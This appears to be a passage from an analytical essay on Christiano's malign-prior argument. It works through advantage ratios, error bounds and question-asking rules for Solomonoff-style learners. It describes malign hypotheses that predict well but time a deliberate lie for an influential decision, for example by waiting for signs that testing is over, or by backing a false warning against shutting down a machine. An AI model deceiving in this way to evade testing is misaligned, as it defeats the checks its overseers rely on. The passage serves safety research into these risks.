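Christiano answered that part of a computation can take more bits to write down than the program that produces it. Suppose the honest hypothesis is a simulation of a person. Another program could run some code $X$ and then run the output of $X$ as a second program. The simulation is then only part of the computation, but if $X$ can generate it from a compressed description, the whole program is shorter than the simulation written out in full. To get an honest hypothesis of the same length, one would have to keep the reasoning that did the compressing and leave out the aims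 of whoever was reasoning. Christiano thought this separation was the central problem. If it always worked, people could use the simplest hypothesis and would need no other defense.

A short calculation shows what the step would be worth. Imagine a fixed piece of code, $c$ bits long, that could take any malign program and print what its simulators really expect, whatever they choose to report. Putting this code in front of each malign program $p$ produces an honest program of $|p|+c$ bits. Together these honest programs weigh

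$$\sum_p 2^{-(|p|+c)}=2^{-c}\,\varepsilon$$

If $\delta$ includes all the programs that make the true hypothesis's predictions, the advantage ratio is then at most $2^c$. Nobody has written such code. It would have to find a civilization's beliefs inside a simulation of its universe, which might take thousands of bits. Even a limit of $2^{1000}$ would be too large to be useful.

The ratio can also exaggerate the number of questions a learner must ask. Cohen noted that a single malign hypothesis with $n$ times the weight of the true one takes only one question to stop, not $n$. Christiano replied that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around $2^{100}$ malign programs shorter than the true one, because one can extend the malign program with garbage bits or useful ones. But garbage bits don't change a program's predictions, so a single answer would eliminate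 all those copies. The extra bits require more questions only if they change when the program makes a false prediction. A hundred bits are enough to pick out any of $2^{100}$ moments, so the worst case is possible, though Cohen doubted that simulators would spread out their false predictions this way.

Cohen also raised the puzzle that if a malign hypothesis can outweigh the truth about our world, then a second malign hypothesis should outweigh the first on data that really came from the first, and so on without end. Christiano saw no reason for this to happen twice. He argued that the first malign hypothesis wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, which speeds up learning the truth, and that the second would have no bad prior to replace. On this account, the ratio reflects how much worse the learner's prior is than the simulators' prior.

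### Would a large ratio be evidence of a simulation?

Kosoy argued in the same discussion that a large ratio couldn't be a problem for AI safety specifically. The ratio should be large only if the laws of our universe become much shorter when they are part of a malign simulation hypothesis. In that case, we are almost certainly in a malign simulation, and we have bigger problems than AI, since the simulators will probably turn the simulation off once the part they need is over.

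Kosoy later added a note saying this was wrong. The argument considers only the laws of physics, but a simulation hypothesis can also shorten the bridge rules. Suppose it shortens the bridge rule by 200 bits but needs 100 bits to describe the simulators' universe. The ratio is then $2^{100}$ in favor of the simulation hypothesis, even though our laws are no shorter in a simulation than outside one. Kosoy's two cases better describe a physicalist learner, which has no bridge rules.

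Christiano's rejoinder applies even if the laws do become shorter. Heavy weight on the simulation hypothesis gives people a reason to believe it only if the prior they wrote down closely matches the one they would endorse. He doubted that it would, because he expected the written prior to omit the anthropic update and the logical facts that a civilization learns as it evolves, and to contain philosophical mistakes.

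Suppose the written prior favors the simulators by 100 bits, but only because it leaves out considerations worth 110 bits against them. The prior that people would endorse then puts the simulators 10 bits behind, which gives the simulation a probability of about 0.1%, while the learner is practically certain of it. As long as the simulators predict correctly, no observation will narrow this gap.

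Kosoy replied that the match only has to be good enough, just as any two reasonable universal machines give similar priors. The comparison seems to support Christiano, because a 200-bit interpreter between two machines allows their priors to differ by a factor of up to $2^{200}$. A learner with plenty of data can tolerate a difference that large, but it could make a harmless ratio hopeless.

A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* took Christiano's worry further in 2025, arguing that if a prior is wrong by a few orders of magnitude, civilizations in the universes it overrates can exploit it. Another participant replied that a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of someone doesn't necessarily start with a high prior. They also thought the problem was avoidable, because anyone who believes that a prior overrates simulations must have a lower estimate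 of their own. The size of the error matters because a learner that asks for help could tolerate an error of three orders of magnitude, which is only about ten bits.

In a later exchange, Kosoy said that removing the bridge rules would end the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage and make confidence thresholds much more practical. Christiano agreed that it would remove one advantage, but said malign hypotheses would still gain by concentrating on influential decisions. He said thresholds require the true hypothesis to be no more than about 30 bits behind the malign ones. If it is further behind, the malign ones have more than 99.9999999% of the weight.

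### What three ratios would demand

The table compares three ratios. The number of questions is the part of Kosoy's count that comes from the ratio. The last column uses a speed prior that halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles, and treats the original ratio as the one before this penalty.

| Advantage ratio | Questions, at most about | Time at one question per second | How much slower malign hypotheses must be to bring the ratio down to $2^{10}$ |
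|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 1,024 | 17 minutes | no slower |
| $2^{25}$ | 34 million | 13 months | $2^{15}$, or about 33,000 times |
| $2^{100}$ | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $4\times10^{22}$ years | $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$ times |

With a ratio of $2^{10}$, one person could answer every question in a morning. A ratio of $2^{25}$ might be manageable for a team if the people whose answers the learner predicts are predictable. If they aren't, Christiano expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio. A ratio of $2^{25}$ would then require about $10^{15}$ questions, which would take 36 million years at one per second.

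A speed penalty could plausibly handle the middle row, because a program that simulates another civilization may well be 33,000 times slower than one that predicts the data directly. The last row requires a much larger slowdown. Our observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If a malign hypothesis had to update that many particles at each step while the true one updated only the Earth's $10^{51}$ electrons, the malign one would be about $10^{29}$ times slower, which is just enough. The penalty would be far too small if the true hypothesis also had to simulate a whole universe, or if the simulators lived in a small one.

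Someone could settle this dispute in the optimists' favor by writing the code that turns malign hypotheses into honest ones and showing that it is short. The theorem Kosoy hopes to prove, that an AI and its user will reach the same beliefs, would answer part of Christiano's objection in a different way, although both could still share a bad prior. Proving the pessimists right would be harder. Someone could exhibit a simple universe, show that civilizations in it control an easily described output channel, and count the bits, but this would establish only that the malign hypotheses are short. To show that the ratio is large, they would also have to show that no honest program is nearly as short, which is difficult because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for given data.

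### The limit on total error

The second dispute begins with the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction attractive. Sterkenburg gives a proof that takes only a few lines. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to a whole sequence of observations $x$, and let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the learner gives it. The learner's probability is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own term:

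$$\xi(x)\ge\delta\,\mu(x)$$

Adding up the losses on single observations corresponds to multiplying their probabilities, so the total loss $L$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the whole sequence. The learner's extra loss is therefore

$$L_\xi(x)-L_\mu(x)=\log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\log_2\frac1\delta$$

For a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the limit is 1,000 bits, no matter when the losses come.

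Now suppose that all the hypotheses make definite predictions and that the prior weights add up to 1. Ordinary errors have already cost the learner 975 bits and eliminated everything except the true hypothesis, with weight $2^{-1000}$, and malign ones with a total weight of $2^{-975}$. The malign hypotheses are ahead by a factor of $2^{25}$. They all tell the same lie at once. The learner gives the truth a probability of about one in 34 million, and when the truth comes out, it loses

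$$\log_2(1+2^{25})\approx25\text{ bits}$$

One confident falsehood, possibly a disastrous one, accounts for a fortieth of what the bound allows.

A limit on total loss also can't distinguish a learner that makes many small errors in its first week from one that makes a catastrophic error years later. Suppose the second learner has malign hypotheses, and the first has others of the same total weight that make ordinary mistakes early on. When hypotheses make definite predictions, a learner's total loss always equals $\log_2$ of 1 over the prior weight that has survived. Once only the true hypothesis is left, that is 1,000 bits for both learners.

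Each lie uses up part of the simulators' lead. The learner believes a lie with probability $p$ only if hypotheses with a fraction $p$ of the remaining weight back it, and the learner discards those hypotheses afterward. With a lead of 25 bits, the simulators can make the learner believe one lie almost completely, or two lies with a probability of 99.9% each, which uses about 10 bits per lie and leaves 5.

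### Errors at a chosen moment

In 2025, commenters debating cut-off induction under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about this. When asked how anyone could know that the selected programs would have no goals of their own, the proponent of cut-off induction answered, "Because we have the prediction error bounds."

The objector thought error bounds could not rule out programs with goals, because they understood the bounds to concern only averages or the long run. Such a program could wait any length of time before making a false prediction that served its goals. The objector offered about $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out these programs. The proponent responded that the bound limits the total expected error the predictor will ever make. The objector already knew that bound, and replied that programs with goals also predict very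 well on average, so they stay far below it and can choose when to make their few deliberate errors.

The proponent described the bound correctly, since it limits a total and doesn't apply only in the long run. But the objector was right about what follows from it, as the example of the two learners shows. The bound is good evidence that cut-off induction will be useful, but no evidence that it will be safe. The proponent's other argument, that a program containing a general learner will seldom be the shortest, belongs to the first dispute because it is about how much weight such programs have.

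The objector also mentioned false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. These can leave a hypothesis's loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on what the learner observes. If a malign hypothesis predicts that shutting down a certain machine would cause a disaster, and people therefore leave it running, the prediction is never tested. Another participant observed that threats can stay credible for longer than promises for this reason. A learner that does what the simulators want will notice if a promised reward fails to arrive, but it won't find out whether they would have carried out a threat. Even so, it may discover a broken promise too late if it had to do something irreversible to earn the reward.

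Theorists who defend Solomonoff induction have acknowledged this gap. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's approach essentially solves the problem of induction, and they present bounds on total error as excellent guarantees. They show that when the data are not random, the learner's probabilities for wrong answers sum to at most $\ln(1/\delta)$ over all future steps. For a 1,000-bit hypothesis, this bound is 693, and a single lie can add at most 1 to the sum. They describe the learning as fast because the probability of a wrong answer is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps $t$. One lie in a billion steps can fall among the exceptions.

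But Rathmanner and Hutter concede that such bounds "say nothing about the nth prediction itself." They go on to give a bound for single steps. If $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$, the probability that the learner gives to a wrong answer at step $n$ lies roughly in the range

$$2^{-K(n)}\le1-M(x_n\mid x_{<n})\le C\cdot2^{-K(n)}$$

where $C$ depends on how complex the environment is but not on $n$.

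The lower limit makes sense because the prior always includes programs that follow the true one until step $n$ and then depart from it, and specifying $n$ takes about $K(n)$ bits. The learner can therefore never be completely sure that a step with a short description will go as usual. This fits Wyeth's point that such steps become rare, so the learner should treat a departure as less likely as time passes.

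The upper limit would protect the learner if $C$ were small. If $C$ is around $2^{1000}$ for a 1,000-bit environment, the limit falls below 1 only at steps whose numbers take more than 1,000 bits to describe. The first $2^{900}$ steps all have shorter descriptions, so the limit wouldn't protect any learner that people could run.

### Trading errors for questions

A learner's exposure to deliberately timed false predictions also depends on how it acts when its hypotheses disagree. Suppose again that the hypotheses make definite predictions, that only the true hypothesis and malign ones remain, and that each malign hypothesis has weight at least $\delta$.

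One rule is to predict by weighted majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the learner makes at most $\log_2(1+\varepsilon/\delta)$ mistakes.

Another rule is to act on the single heaviest hypothesis. Cohen pointed out that the limit on errors is then inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true hypothesis, whereas for full Bayesian prediction it is logarithmic in that weight. Each mistake may eliminate only one hypothesis, so there can be as many mistakes as there are malign hypotheses. A third rule is to act only when all the hypotheses agree and otherwise ask a human. A learner that follows this rule makes no mistakes, but it has to ask whenever even one malign hypothesis disagrees with the rest.

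| Rule | Errors, at most about | Questions, at most about | With a ratio of $2^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority vote | $\log_2(1+\varepsilon/\delta)$ | none | 25 errors |
| Follow the heaviest hypothesis | $\varepsilon/\delta$ | none | 34 million errors |
| Act only if all agree | none | $\varepsilon/\delta$ | 34 million questions |

Following the heaviest hypothesis is clearly worse than voting. The choice between voting and unanimity depends on how much harm an error would do. In the worst case with a ratio of $2^{25}$, voting makes 25 errors, and unanimity replaces each of them with about 1.3 million questions. That would be absurd for a restaurant recommender, which could make 25 bad recommendations and still be useful. But if a single error could give the simulators lasting control, 25 are far too many, and the questions may be worth asking. With a ratio of $2^{100}$, voting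 allows up to 100 errors, while unanimity could require more questions than anyone could ever answer.

A small enough advantage ratio would end the second dispute. If $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{-10}$, then once only malign and true hypotheses remain, the learner never gives a lie a probability above 0.1%. A sharper version of the theorem about total error wouldn't end the dispute, because nobody disputes that theorem.

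If the ratio is large, the outcome depends on feedback. One critic of the malign-prior argument held that enough training data will eliminate the malign hypotheses before anyone relies on the learner. Christiano answered that these hypotheses can answer correctly except on important decisions for which nobody can supply feedback. He agreed that the problem wouldn't matter if people could get feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. But he added that people must be able to recognize the right answer and also find the situations in which a hypothesis would give a wrong one, before the first such situation arises in practice.

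Kosoy and Hubinger disagreed about whether testing could do this. Kosoy proposed training and testing a predictor in artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior. If the real world were effectively another draw from the same prior, a malign predictor could not distinguish a test from real use. Running it in $n$ such worlds, each for as long as people meant to use it, would reduce the chance of a failure in use to about $1/n$. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take about a million full-length trials, which Kosoy admitted was prohibitively many, though not exponentially many.

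Hubinger accepted that testing might catch a predictor that fails at random, but not one that waits for a sign that the tests are over. Any system trained on internet text could pick up such signs, including the date. Hubinger also doubted that a system trained only on artificial worlds could compete with one trained on real data. Kosoy replied that the disagreement was really about whether the real world resembles a draw from the prior, which Cohen's theorems also assume. To settle the matter, a test would have to include situations that simulators couldn't distinguish from the decisions they were waiting for.
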